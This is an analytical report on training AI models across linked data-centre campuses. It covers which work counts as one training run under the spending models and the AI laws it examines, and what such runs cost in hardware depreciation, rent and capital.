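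A shared pool needs much less from the network than one synchronised run does. In reinforcement learning, for example, most of the chips only generate practice answers. The largest reinforcement learning job for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 chips to generate answers and 768 to update the weights, according to *MAI-1*, a page from the same collection of notes as *Multicluster training*. Chips that generate answers need fresh weights only from time to time, so they could be on another campus with a fairly ordinary connection. Speirs's description could fit such an arrangement even if all the pre-training happened in one place.

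The link to older supercomputers also suggests that the sites operate as a pool. In a synchronised run, the slowest chips limit the speed unless the software gives them a smaller share of each batch, so it is simpler to give an older machine a separate task. Both descriptions support the claim that the sites can share work, but Guthrie's post is more specific about how Microsoft assigns it and probably better reflects how the company uses the network day to day.

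#### No known model from both sites

Neither article names a model that Microsoft or a customer trained on both sites at once, and no such disclosure had come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that no model has been trained that way. Microsoft promotes the network as a way to train across sites, so it would have good reason to publicise a success. But Fairwater also serves OpenAI, and Microsoft may not be free to reveal how a customer uses it.

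The models Microsoft has trained for itself were too small to need a second campus. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company pre-trained MAI-Base-1, which has about one trillion parameters, on roughly 8,000 chips in a cluster that Microsoft operates. The *MAI-1* notes quote the same report as placing the chips in one "logical cluster at one site", guess that the site is in Arizona, and calculate that pre-training took about three weeks.

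Its successor, MAI-Base-2, took 38 days to train on 16,000 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. At Fairwater's density of 72 chips and 140 kilowatts per rack, they would need about 31 megawatts, a small part of what a large campus can supply. For MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of training speed, Microsoft assembled 8,192 chips in 128 racks. That was the largest cluster of its type in the benchmark, but far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of chips that Microsoft wants to connect.

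### Google and OpenAI

Google has the best claim to have trained a frontier model on several campuses, well before Fairwater opened. It first released Gemini in December 2023, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, said the model trained "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". *Multicluster training* quotes Kurian and cites Google's paper on the model in support.

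Google grouped its TPU chips into superpods of 4,096 chips connected by a shared optical switch. Each superpod held a copy of the model, and Google used data parallelism between superpods, both within and across data centres. Training was synchronous, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design.

The distance between the sites is not publicly known. Kurian distinguished sites from the clusters within them, so "sites" probably meant more than neighbouring halls, but we could learn much less about a link like Fairwater's from sites 20 km apart than from sites in different states. Discussing Fairwater, Russinovich said that companies need to be able to train across several regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". If that is right, Google's sites were presumably all in one region, though Russinovich may have overlooked Gemini or been thinking only of much larger runs.

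The evidence about OpenAI is more ambiguous. The company has confirmed that it used multicluster training for GPT-4.5, its large model of early 2025. A cluster is a group of chips on one local network, and a campus can contain several, so the run may have stayed on one campus. An OpenAI paper on stabilising the power supply of data centres, which *Multicluster training* also quotes, suggests that the company prefers to keep the chips together. The OpenAI paper describes the machines in a large synchronous job as co-located, filling most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". But an electricity grid can cover a large area, so those data centres could still be far apart.

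#### The network inside OpenAI's largest clusters

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies. It describes MRC, a protocol for moving data between chips, which OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. OpenAI has trained its latest frontier models with MRC, including models for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

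MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over many paths at once, typically more than a hundred. If a packet is lost, the sending network card treats that path as failed and switches to another within a few tens of microseconds. It keeps testing the old path in the background and uses it again once enough test packets get through. The switches forward packets along fixed routes and do not reroute them around failures.

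During a pre-training job on 50,000 chips, a faulty optical component repeatedly cut the links to three of its machines. The whole job had to wait for them and ran about 25 percent slower for a minute, then recovered. Before MRC, many network failures would have interrupted training. In another job, on 75,000 chips, four switches in the middle of the network needed a reboot. In the case Araujo and colleagues show in detail, throughput dipped briefly when the switch first failed, and the reboot did not affect it.

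These numbers are better evidence about large clusters than about multi-campus runs. The 50,000-chip job ran on a single cluster. A design in the same paper connects up to 131,072 chips with only two layers of switches, so a 75,000-chip job would also fit in one cluster. A short message takes about 6.5 microseconds to travel between distant parts of such a cluster, while even light would need more than 800 times as long to travel between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

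Araujo and colleagues mention that they use an extension of their routing scheme to forward data between clusters. This supports the claim that OpenAI or Microsoft has connected clusters to each other, but it doesn't show whether those clusters were on different campuses or whether the data belonged to one training job.

### Meta's buildings and the Prometheus campus

Meta has published much more about distance. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building. For Llama 4, released in 2025, it used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Li and colleagues report that Meta has run jobs of this size across buildings ever since, keeping chip utilisation high and the network stable. This is the best-documented of the five cases because it has a named model, a chip count and a description of the method.

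But the buildings were close together. Li and colleagues use the term "cross-building" for distances from about ten to hundreds of kilometres, and they place Meta's 100,000-chip jobs at the lower end. They measured that 99 percent of messages between buildings in these jobs arrived within 85 microseconds. Light travels 17 km through fibre in that time, and switches account for part of the delay, so the fibre must have been shorter than 17 km. Llama 4 therefore shows that a frontier run can span more than one building, and perhaps more than one campus, but it is not a precedent for a link of 1,100 km.

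#### How much speed Meta loses

Li and colleagues give no simple figure for how much efficiency Meta's production runs lose by running across buildings. The link between buildings has an eighth to a third of the bandwidth the chips could use, but utilisation remains high, probably because the chips exchange most of their data while they are calculating.

For longer distances, the engineers relied on experiments and simulations. They connected the test clusters through reels of up to 500 km of optical fibre, so they could vary the distance without moving any chips. The time for most exchanges grew in proportion to the distance. For one large exchange, which combined two gigabytes of data among 16 chips, they had to adjust the communication software by hand beyond 100 km.

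Li and colleagues simulated a dense model on 100,000 chips, with the bandwidth between buildings cut to a quarter of its usual level. Pipeline parallelism across the link was then at most 6.6 percent slower than the data parallelism Meta uses. The choice between the two seems to matter less at this scale than in the small tests.

In another simulation, training steps became much longer when the delay between two buildings rose to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to 200 km of fibre. The simulation divided about 8,000 chips equally between the buildings and passed the gradients around rings of 1,024 chips, with 62 exchanges in every training step. Each chip in such a ring sends only a small piece of data at a time, so the delay on the link accounts for most of the time each exchange takes. Nvidia's hierarchical all-reduce avoided this problem between Chicago and Ashburn.

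In experiments and simulations, Li and colleagues found configurations up to 65 percent faster than the one Meta uses in production. This is the most extreme case, but it suggests that a company could lose much speed by using a method that works between neighbouring buildings over hundreds of kilometres without changing it.

#### Muse Wonder, trained on one campus

Meta trained its newest frontier models on one campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used the first phase of its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, to train the Muse models, including Muse Wonder. Two years earlier, the site was a conventional data centre site that handled web traffic. It now has hundreds of thousands of chips in older data centres, new AI buildings and structures that Meta can put up quickly. Miles of fibre connect them, and Meta operates them as a single machine.

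This makes Prometheus a useful comparison for judging how much distance slows training. Meta's *goodput*, the share of time in which a job makes useful progress, was more than 85 percent during Muse Wonder's pre-training and more than 90 percent during reinforcement learning. Meta therefore lost up to 15 percent of the pre-training time even though all the chips were on one campus. Nvidia lost less than 4 percent to distance in its two-city test. That test was far smaller, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the size of a run can reduce efficiency more than distance does.

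Failures are a large part of the problem. Muse Wonder's training was interrupted about once every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 28 minutes. Meta has since improved the figure to more than 54,000 chip-hours, but it intends to expand Prometheus to about a million chips working in lockstep. If nothing else changed, a job using all of them would stop about every three minutes.

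### Why companies link their sites

Companies link sites mainly because they can get only so much power in one place. Microsoft says it built the second Fairwater site far from the first, even though chips need to exchange data quickly, because of the availability of land and power. It says this has made spreading the work across locations attractive and, by now, necessary. In the engineering post, Guthrie writes that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Russinovich had earlier called training across data centres inevitable and suggested that it might become the only feasible way to train some models.

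Li and colleagues give the same reason for Meta's interest in longer distances. They expect future models to need millions of chips, and argue that grid limits will prevent single locations from supporting even hundreds of thousands in one synchronous job. The distance between buildings will then depend on where Meta can find power and cooling, and some of its regions may be more than 200 km apart.

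At Fairwater's rack power of about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would need about 194 megawatts of IT power, and a job on 500,000 would need nearly a gigawatt. The largest jobs that Meta and OpenAI have described are close to 200 megawatts, and an American grid connection of that size takes years. Some sites can support several times as many chips, and Meta's expansion in Ohio contradicts Li and colleagues' more pessimistic view of what one location can supply. But such sites are scarce, and a company that already owns several large campuses may be able to link them sooner than it can get the same amount of power at a new site.

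The reliability of the power supply matters as well. Microsoft chose Atlanta for its reliable grid, which it says can supply power 99.99 percent of the time at the usual cost of 99.9 percent. This let Microsoft leave out on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips, which saved money and shortened construction. A company that wants such a grid has to build where one exists, even if its other campus is hundreds of kilometres away.

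A synchronous job also strains the local grid, because many thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. OpenAI has to ramp up its large jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the grid, according to Araujo and colleagues. Microsoft and its partners have developed three remedies: software that gives the chips extra work when their activity drops, power limits enforced by the chips, and on-site energy storage. Dividing a job equally between two campuses would halve the swing in power demand at each, although Microsoft does not give this as a reason for linking its sites.

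Equipment suppliers expect more companies to follow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has introduced networking products for what the company calls "scale-across" training, and Nvidia has proposed changes to NCCL, the software its chips use to exchange data, so that it can work between data centres. *Multicluster training* takes this as a strong sign that the technique is becoming mainstream. It certainly shows demand, but the same tools would also help a company that trains in several buildings on one campus.

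Companies have built these links before any training run has been shown to need them. MAI-Base-1, Muse Wonder and OpenAI's 50,000-chip job each fitted on one site. A second campus becomes hard to avoid only when a company wants more chips for one run than its largest site can power. With hardware like Fairwater's, a one-gigawatt campus could power about half a million chips.

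## When does work at separate sites count as one run?

Two linked campuses can share a synchronised job, do different work for the same model, or train separate models. To compare the cost of a run across both campuses with a spending ceiling, we first have to decide which of this work belongs to the run. There are at least four plausible tests:

- **Same weights:** both campuses calculate updates to one set of weights.
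- **Every step:** the campuses synchronise within each training step.
- **Same final model:** the work on both campuses goes into the weights the developer keeps, either directly or as training data.
- **One budget:** a single spending decision paid for the work on both campuses.

The answers depend on how the campuses divide the work:

| Arrangement | Same weights | Every step | Same final model | One budget |
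|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both train one model and synchronise at each step | yes | yes | yes | usually |
| Both train one model and synchronise every few hundred steps | yes | no | yes | usually |
| One updates the weights, the other generates reinforcement learning attempts or synthetic data | no | no | yes | usually |
| They train different models, or one runs experiments | no | no | no | often |

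Requiring sites to synchronise at every step is too strict a test of whether their work counts as one run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, calculate that over a slow internet connection, synchronising every 500 steps instead of every step could raise the share of time in which chips do useful work from 6 percent to 97 percent. The developer would still pay for chips at both sites and get one model, so it would be strange to count the work as two runs.

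The one-budget test is too broad. A company can approve a year's computing budget in one decision, and the money may pay for several models, hundreds of experiments and the chips that serve customers.

The other two tests give different results only when one campus produces training material for the other. This used to be a minor case, but reinforcement learning has made it important.

### One coordinator or many contributors

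Budgets are also a poor guide when many parties contribute chips. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In *distributed training*, one central organisation coordinates work at several distant sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, though they note that the distances between its data centres are not public. In *decentralised training*, a community provides the chips and no central organisation is in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet.

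A run across Microsoft's Fairwater sites would count as distributed training. A run in which the developer rents another company's chips would also count, because the developer still coordinates and pays for the work.

In a decentralised run, many people may pay for chips that all update the same weights. The one-budget test would count this as many small runs, even though together they produce only one model. A forecaster who wants to know what the model cost has to add up everyone's contribution.

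Decentralised training hardly affects the spending ceiling for now. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the field's most prominent startups had raised about $145 million in total, less than 0.001 percent of US GDP. They also found that no training protocol was fully decentralised yet.

### Reinforcement learning on two campuses

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software scores the attempts and changes the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into three parts: generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. Only the updates require chips to exchange gradients, so a site that generates attempts sends back little more than text and scores.

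Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained a coding model with about a trillion parameters in this way. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the work went round in a loop:

1. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated attempts at programming tasks. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran this part for Cursor.
2. The training cluster collected the scored attempts and updated the weights.
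3. After each update, it uploaded the changes to shared cloud storage. Compressed, they took up only a few gigabytes, whereas a full 16-bit copy of the model takes about 2 terabytes.
4. Each generating cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the new weights. It could switch to them in the middle of an attempt.

The generating clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster, and training never paused for an upload. The job used GPUs in three regions, but the weight updates probably took place at one site, because Cursor refers to the training cluster in the singular. New weights went out at every step, but the clusters were not synchronising in the sense of the every-step test, because the generating clusters had no gradients to combine and often worked with slightly old weights.

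In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1, the same-weights test would count only the 768 chips that updated the weights, or 16 percent of the total. The other 4,096 chips generated answers. Putting them on a second campus would have produced much the same model for about the same money, so a test that excludes them doesn't measure what the model cost.

#### Passes, FLOP and chips

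Estimates of how much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts vary widely with the measure used. Counting forward and backward passes greatly overstates generation's share of the arithmetic. A forward pass produces the model's output, and a backward pass calculates how to change the weights. Kryś and colleagues write that there can easily be 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, but the model needs a forward pass for each token it writes, while one backward pass can handle the whole attempt.

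A model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. If the developer generates k tokens for every token used in training, then:

- generation's share of FLOP = 2k ÷ (2k + 6) = k ÷ (k + 3)

When the developer trains once on every attempt, k is 1 and generation takes 25 percent of the FLOP. When only a tenth of the generated text is good enough to train on, k is 10 and generation takes 77 percent. Scoring the attempts would add to the total, especially if another large model does it.

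In Microsoft's job, 84 percent of the chips generated answers. This may be partly because Microsoft discarded many attempts. But chips also tend to work less efficiently when they generate text, because they must read the weights from memory again for each new token. Since an hour on a chip costs the same however efficiently the chip works, the share of chips is a better guide to spending than the share of FLOP.

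### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

For several years, nearly all the compute for a leading language model went into pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-1 and GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 increased it by another factor of ten, but developers then began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train existing models further.

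OpenAI is the clearest example. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o as their base model, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet got a model better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Figures for the exact share are scarce. The highest comes from Cursor, which states that 85 percent of the compute for its 2026 model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The other 15 percent went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, trained by the Chinese company Moonshot. The 85 percent may include further pre-training on code, which was part of Cursor's training of Composer 2, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is probably lower. Cursor also had an unusual reason to concentrate on later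 training, since it could download the base model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Researchers took a small model at different stages of pre-training and spent the rest of the budget on reinforcement learning. With small budgets, the best share for reinforcement learning was only 5 percent, because a weak model gained little from it. With larger budgets, more pre-training brought diminishing returns, and the best share rose to 32 percent. The model had 20 million parameters, a fifty-thousandth as many as Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier model, but the explanation for the trend seems likely to hold at larger scales.

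Reinforcement learning's share may not keep rising. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, and a developer that resumes scaling pre-training could lower the share again. Even a third would be too large to leave out of the cost of a run.

### How laws count training compute

Lawmakers have had to answer a similar question, because several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A developer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a run among several cloud providers, so that each provider sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this *compute structuring*, and warn that training methods that synchronise infrequently make it easier. A threshold is therefore of little use unless it applies to the total compute across all sites.

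#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward this total. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

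They define training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights counts, much as in the same-weights test. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer generally has to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which is close to the same-final-model test.

The second definition counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. By the formula above, generation would account for 77 percent of the FLOP in this example if the same model generates the samples and learns from them. The guidelines don't specifically mention reinforcement learning attempts here, but the general rule appears to cover them.

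Developers may leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- evaluating the model and testing its safety
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate
- training separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning

Location does not affect whether work counts as one run. One of the Commission's formulas multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, and developers add up the results for different periods. If a developer combines the weights of separately trained models, the compute for all of them counts. Two campuses that train their own copies for weeks and then average the weights would therefore have trained one model.

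#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention where the work takes place, so a developer has no reason under it to leave out a second campus. It doesn't mention synthetic data either. Generating attempts is plainly part of reinforcement learning, but it is less clear whether a developer has to count compute used to produce text for pre-training. The law is in force, and the National Law Review notes that a state agency has to review its definitions every year.

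New York's RAISE Act originally used a unit much like Cotra's, also based on rental prices. The original bill, on the New York State Senate's website, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It priced the compute in the "final training run" at average published US cloud prices.

New York has since dropped the dollar threshold and adopted nearly the same definition as California. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), points out that later training can now push a model over the threshold even if its pre-training did not. If compute were split between pre-training and later training as it was for Composer 2.5, a base model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁶ in total.

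### The test that fits the spending model

Cotra's ceiling applies to the final run, which produces the weights the developer keeps, so the same-final-model test fits it best. Under this test, two campuses working on the same final model count as one run even if they rarely synchronise. A campus that only generates attempts or synthetic data for that model is also part of the run, but one that trains another model or runs experiments is not.

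Cotra's starting point supports counting reinforcement learning as part of a run. She projected the growth in spending from AlphaStar, which relied largely on reinforcement learning, so a definition limited to pre-training would exclude much of that run.

A successful experiment also improves the final model in a sense, so counting a run's compute requires a rule for which experiments to include. Under the Commission's distinction, which works well here, compute counts if its output enters the weights, through an update or as training data, but not if it only teaches the developer's staff something. For example, if a developer tests a method for generating synthetic data and discards the data, the test is research, but if the developer trains the final model on it, the compute used to generate it belongs to the run.

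Reused base models are harder to deal with. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-4o's pre-training contributed to o1, o3 and GPT-5, so the test includes it in each model's total. That is reasonable for comparing one model's compute with what a transformative model might need, but adding the totals to estimate OpenAI's spending would count the same pre-training several times.

The Commission instead treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Read literally, this would make o1, o3 and GPT-5 a single model, even where the work on one contributed nothing to the weights of another. For the spending model, it makes more sense to count only the work that contributed to the weights in question.

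Reuse also weakens the link between a model's compute and what anyone agreed to pay at one time. Cursor benefited from pre-training that Moonshot had paid for. A developer that kept improving the same weights for years could spend more than the ceiling in total without ever approving a run of that size. Cotra's model has a single decision about one final run, so it is unclear from the model whether the limit applies to each stage or to their sum.

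The test leaves out most of a developer's research spending. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research compute at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The total also excludes the training of parent models. A company could move work from the final run into experiments, or have its new model learn from a larger one, and appear further below the ceiling without spending any less.

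## Which costs belong to the run?

The same-final-model test determines which chips count toward a run, but not how much their use costs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final run cost $40 million. The purchase price is twenty times higher because the run used up only a small part of the chips' value.

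There are three usual ways to price a run:

- capital cost = hardware + buildings, land and power equipment
- amortised cost = the value that hardware and buildings lose during the run + energy
- rental cost = chip-hours × the market price of a chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues' own version of capital cost is narrower, since it covers chips, servers and the network between them but not the site. Their version of amortised cost leaves out the site too. It follows the market value of the hardware, which falls as newer chips offer more computation per dollar. They put the fall at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth 72 percent of its price after one year and 52 percent after two. The run then bears the loss in value that occurs while it lasts:

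- value at the start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)
- hardware cost of the run ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The factor 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the rate at which a chip loses value at any moment, expressed per year.

Cottier and colleagues base rental cost on the price that cloud companies charge customers who commit for three years, because large customers negotiate discounts on the hourly list price. The resulting rental cost is still about twice the amortised cost on average, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, their summary of the study. A cloud company's price also has to cover its buildings, idle hardware and profit.

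Few developers publish both their chip-hours and their bills, so it is hard to check either method. Meta's language model OPT-175B cost $1.98 million at the hourly rate in its training logbook. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was $0.7 million. The final run of BLOOM, a model of about the same size, cost roughly $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised figures are generally accurate to within a factor of three or four.

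### A gigawatt of chips for 100 days

Company accounts usually spread the cost of an asset evenly over its useful life, which makes the calculation simpler:

- amortised cost = s × T × (H ÷ L_H + B ÷ L_B) + energy

Here s is the share of the site that the run uses, and T is the length of the run in years. H is the price of the hardware and L_H is its useful life. B and L_B are the price and useful life of the buildings and everything else on the site.

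Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. Suppose one run occupies the whole site for 100 days, the hardware lasts five years and the buildings last fifteen. The electricity inputs come from an Epoch AI model of yearly running costs: 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14 percent extra for cooling and other overhead, and an average draw of 71 percent of capacity.

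- hardware: 100/365 × $26 billion ÷ 5 = $1.42 billion
- buildings: 100/365 × $12 billion ÷ 15 = $0.22 billion
- electricity: 1 million kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 2,400 hours × $0.0834 = $0.16 billion
- total: about $1.8 billion

A synchronised training run probably draws more than 71 percent of capacity, but even at full power the electricity would cost only $0.23 billion. The length of the run and the life of the hardware matter far more:

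| Hardware life | 30 days | 100 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 4 years | $0.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 5 years | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 6 years | $0.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.2 billion |

Runs much longer than 270 days are unlikely. Training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of money. A developer who started later could finish with a better model, because chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime.

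The formula leaves out the cost of money. Whoever pays $38 billion for a site gives up the return that the same sum could have earned elsewhere, or pays interest on it. Epoch AI's yearly model includes this by multiplying each capital cost by a *capital recovery factor*, the constant yearly payment that would repay one dollar with interest over the life of the asset. For an interest rate r and a life of n years:

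- capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Epoch AI calculates a yearly charge of 0.24 of the upfront cost for servers and networks, compared with 0.20 if that cost is spread evenly over five years without interest. For the facility, the charge is 0.13, about twice the 0.067 from an even spread over fifteen years. With maintenance, staff, taxes and water added, a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, or $2.3 billion per 100 days. The yearly cost is about $13 billion ($3.6 billion per 100 days) if the hardware lasts three years, and $7 billion ($1.9 billion per 100 days) if it lasts seven.

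#### How much does a gigawatt cost to build?

Published estimates of the capital cost of a gigawatt vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gives $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. At that price, the formula without interest gives $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion per 100 days for hardware lives of four to five years. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. If hardware and buildings make up the same shares of these estimates as of Epoch AI's, the same 100-day run would cost between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion with a five-year hardware life.

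Part of the spread may come from different definitions of a gigawatt. Cooling and power distribution use some of a site's power, so a gigawatt of total power supports fewer servers than a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of total power typically costs only $30 billion. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. That is about $32 billion per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion, but the 1.1 gigawatts probably include cooling.

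### How long does the hardware last?

Investors have been arguing about hardware life since late 2025 because it greatly affects the big cloud companies' profits. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over a four-year life but $5,000 a year if the same chip is written off over eight. The companies used to write off servers over three or four years and now take five or six, as *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years back to five, citing faster progress in AI. At about the same time, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

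Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because it assumes long useful lives for its equipment. Cooper is not persuaded. A useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can choose different lives for the same server. A company that chooses too long a life also has to correct its accounts later. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges when it decided to retire some equipment early.

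The chips can last that long. Google's cloud business switched off its last Nvidia P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Staff at one research cluster replaced less than 1 percent of its H100s a year.

But a chip that still works may not earn enough to justify its electricity and floor space. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that hardware is economically obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital, and that AI hardware reaches this point well before five or six years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives this argument some support, since computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If old chips lost value at the same pace, a four-year-old chip would be worth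 a fifth of its original price.

So far, rents haven't followed that path. Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, and four years later an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Epoch AI had used about $2 an hour for a run in 2025. These rents are better evidence for a long life than the chips' survival, because they show that customers still want the chips. But they come from a time of scarcity, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes, and a glut could bring them down quickly. A hardware life of four to five years seems reasonable, with three as a pessimistic case.

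Spreading the cost of chips evenly over their life may understate the cost of a frontier developer's largest run, because the developer usually wants the newest chips for it. Zeoli argues that a chip earns most of its money early, and it would also lose most of its value early if prices follow performance. If performance improves 49 percent a year, $26 billion of new hardware would lose $2.7 billion in value in its first 100 days, but only $1.2 billion over 100 days two years later.

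### What the market charges

Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4, the largest training run known by mid-2026, in two ways. It first estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which came to $490 million at rents of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. It then calculated how much value the chips would lose during the run as hardware improved, and added the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. This total was also $490 million.

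The agreement partly reflects when Epoch AI chose its rents. The same chip-hours would cost $674 million at the October 2026 index price and $868 million at $3.53 an hour, the median rate providers were advertising. Rents for the newest chips have risen much more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though some of that rise came from changes in the mix of chips on offer.

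A gigawatt run looks more expensive at rental prices than at amortised cost. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power for each H100, so a gigawatt could supply around 700,000 of them. Renting that many for 100 days would cost $3.4 billion at $2 an hour each, or $4.6 billion at $2.74, compared with about $2 billion in amortised cost. No cloud company is likely to have 700,000 chips free at the index price, so the actual rent would depend on a private contract.

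These sums are large compared with the costs of past runs. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's amortised estimates, shows that the record cost of a single run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. A run using a gigawatt for 100 days would cost about four times as much as Grok 4.

### Should one run carry the whole site?

There is a serious argument for using the capital cost anyway, because someone has to buy a gigawatt of chips, or borrow the money for them, before anyone can train on them. A board that approves a $38 billion site risks the full amount. If the first model disappoints, the builders and chip makers will not refund the cost of the site's remaining years. The hardware also loses value quickly. If prices follow the performance trend, $26 billion of new servers would be worth about $17 billion after one year and $12 billion after two.

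A government might even build a secret campus in a remote place just to train one model, with no customers to serve and no plan for the site afterwards. Saying that the run cost $2 billion would be misleading if the country had spent $38 billion to make it possible.

In that case the capital cost is close to the right figure but too high, because the government could sell the chips afterward. As Cooper explains, depreciation applies to the cost of an asset minus what the owner expects to recover at the end. Selling half a million chips at once would push down their price, and the buildings might be worth little to anyone else, but whatever the government recovers should still be subtracted from the cost of the run.

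Before and after any one run, an ordinary campus is used to train other models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. Eighteen 100-day runs fit into five years, and charging each of them the full capital cost of a $38 billion site would give a total of $684 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure across all its work in the third quarter of 2026, enough to pay for about four 100-day runs at one gigawatt.

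Amortised cost already accounts for committing the money early, as long as it includes the cost of capital. Most of the difference between $1.8 billion and $2.3 billion is the return the owner needs on money tied up in the site. An investor who thinks the venture is riskier can use a higher interest rate or a shorter hardware life. With a three-year hardware life, the run costs $3.6 billion, less than a tenth of the capital cost.

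Capital cost also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. One gigawatt for 100 days provides the same number of chip-hours as two gigawatts for 50 days. If the chips work equally efficiently, both runs perform the same number of FLOP and have the same amortised cost, but the faster one needs $76 billion of equipment instead of $38 billion. A forecaster who used capital cost to measure size would conclude that the faster run was twice as large.

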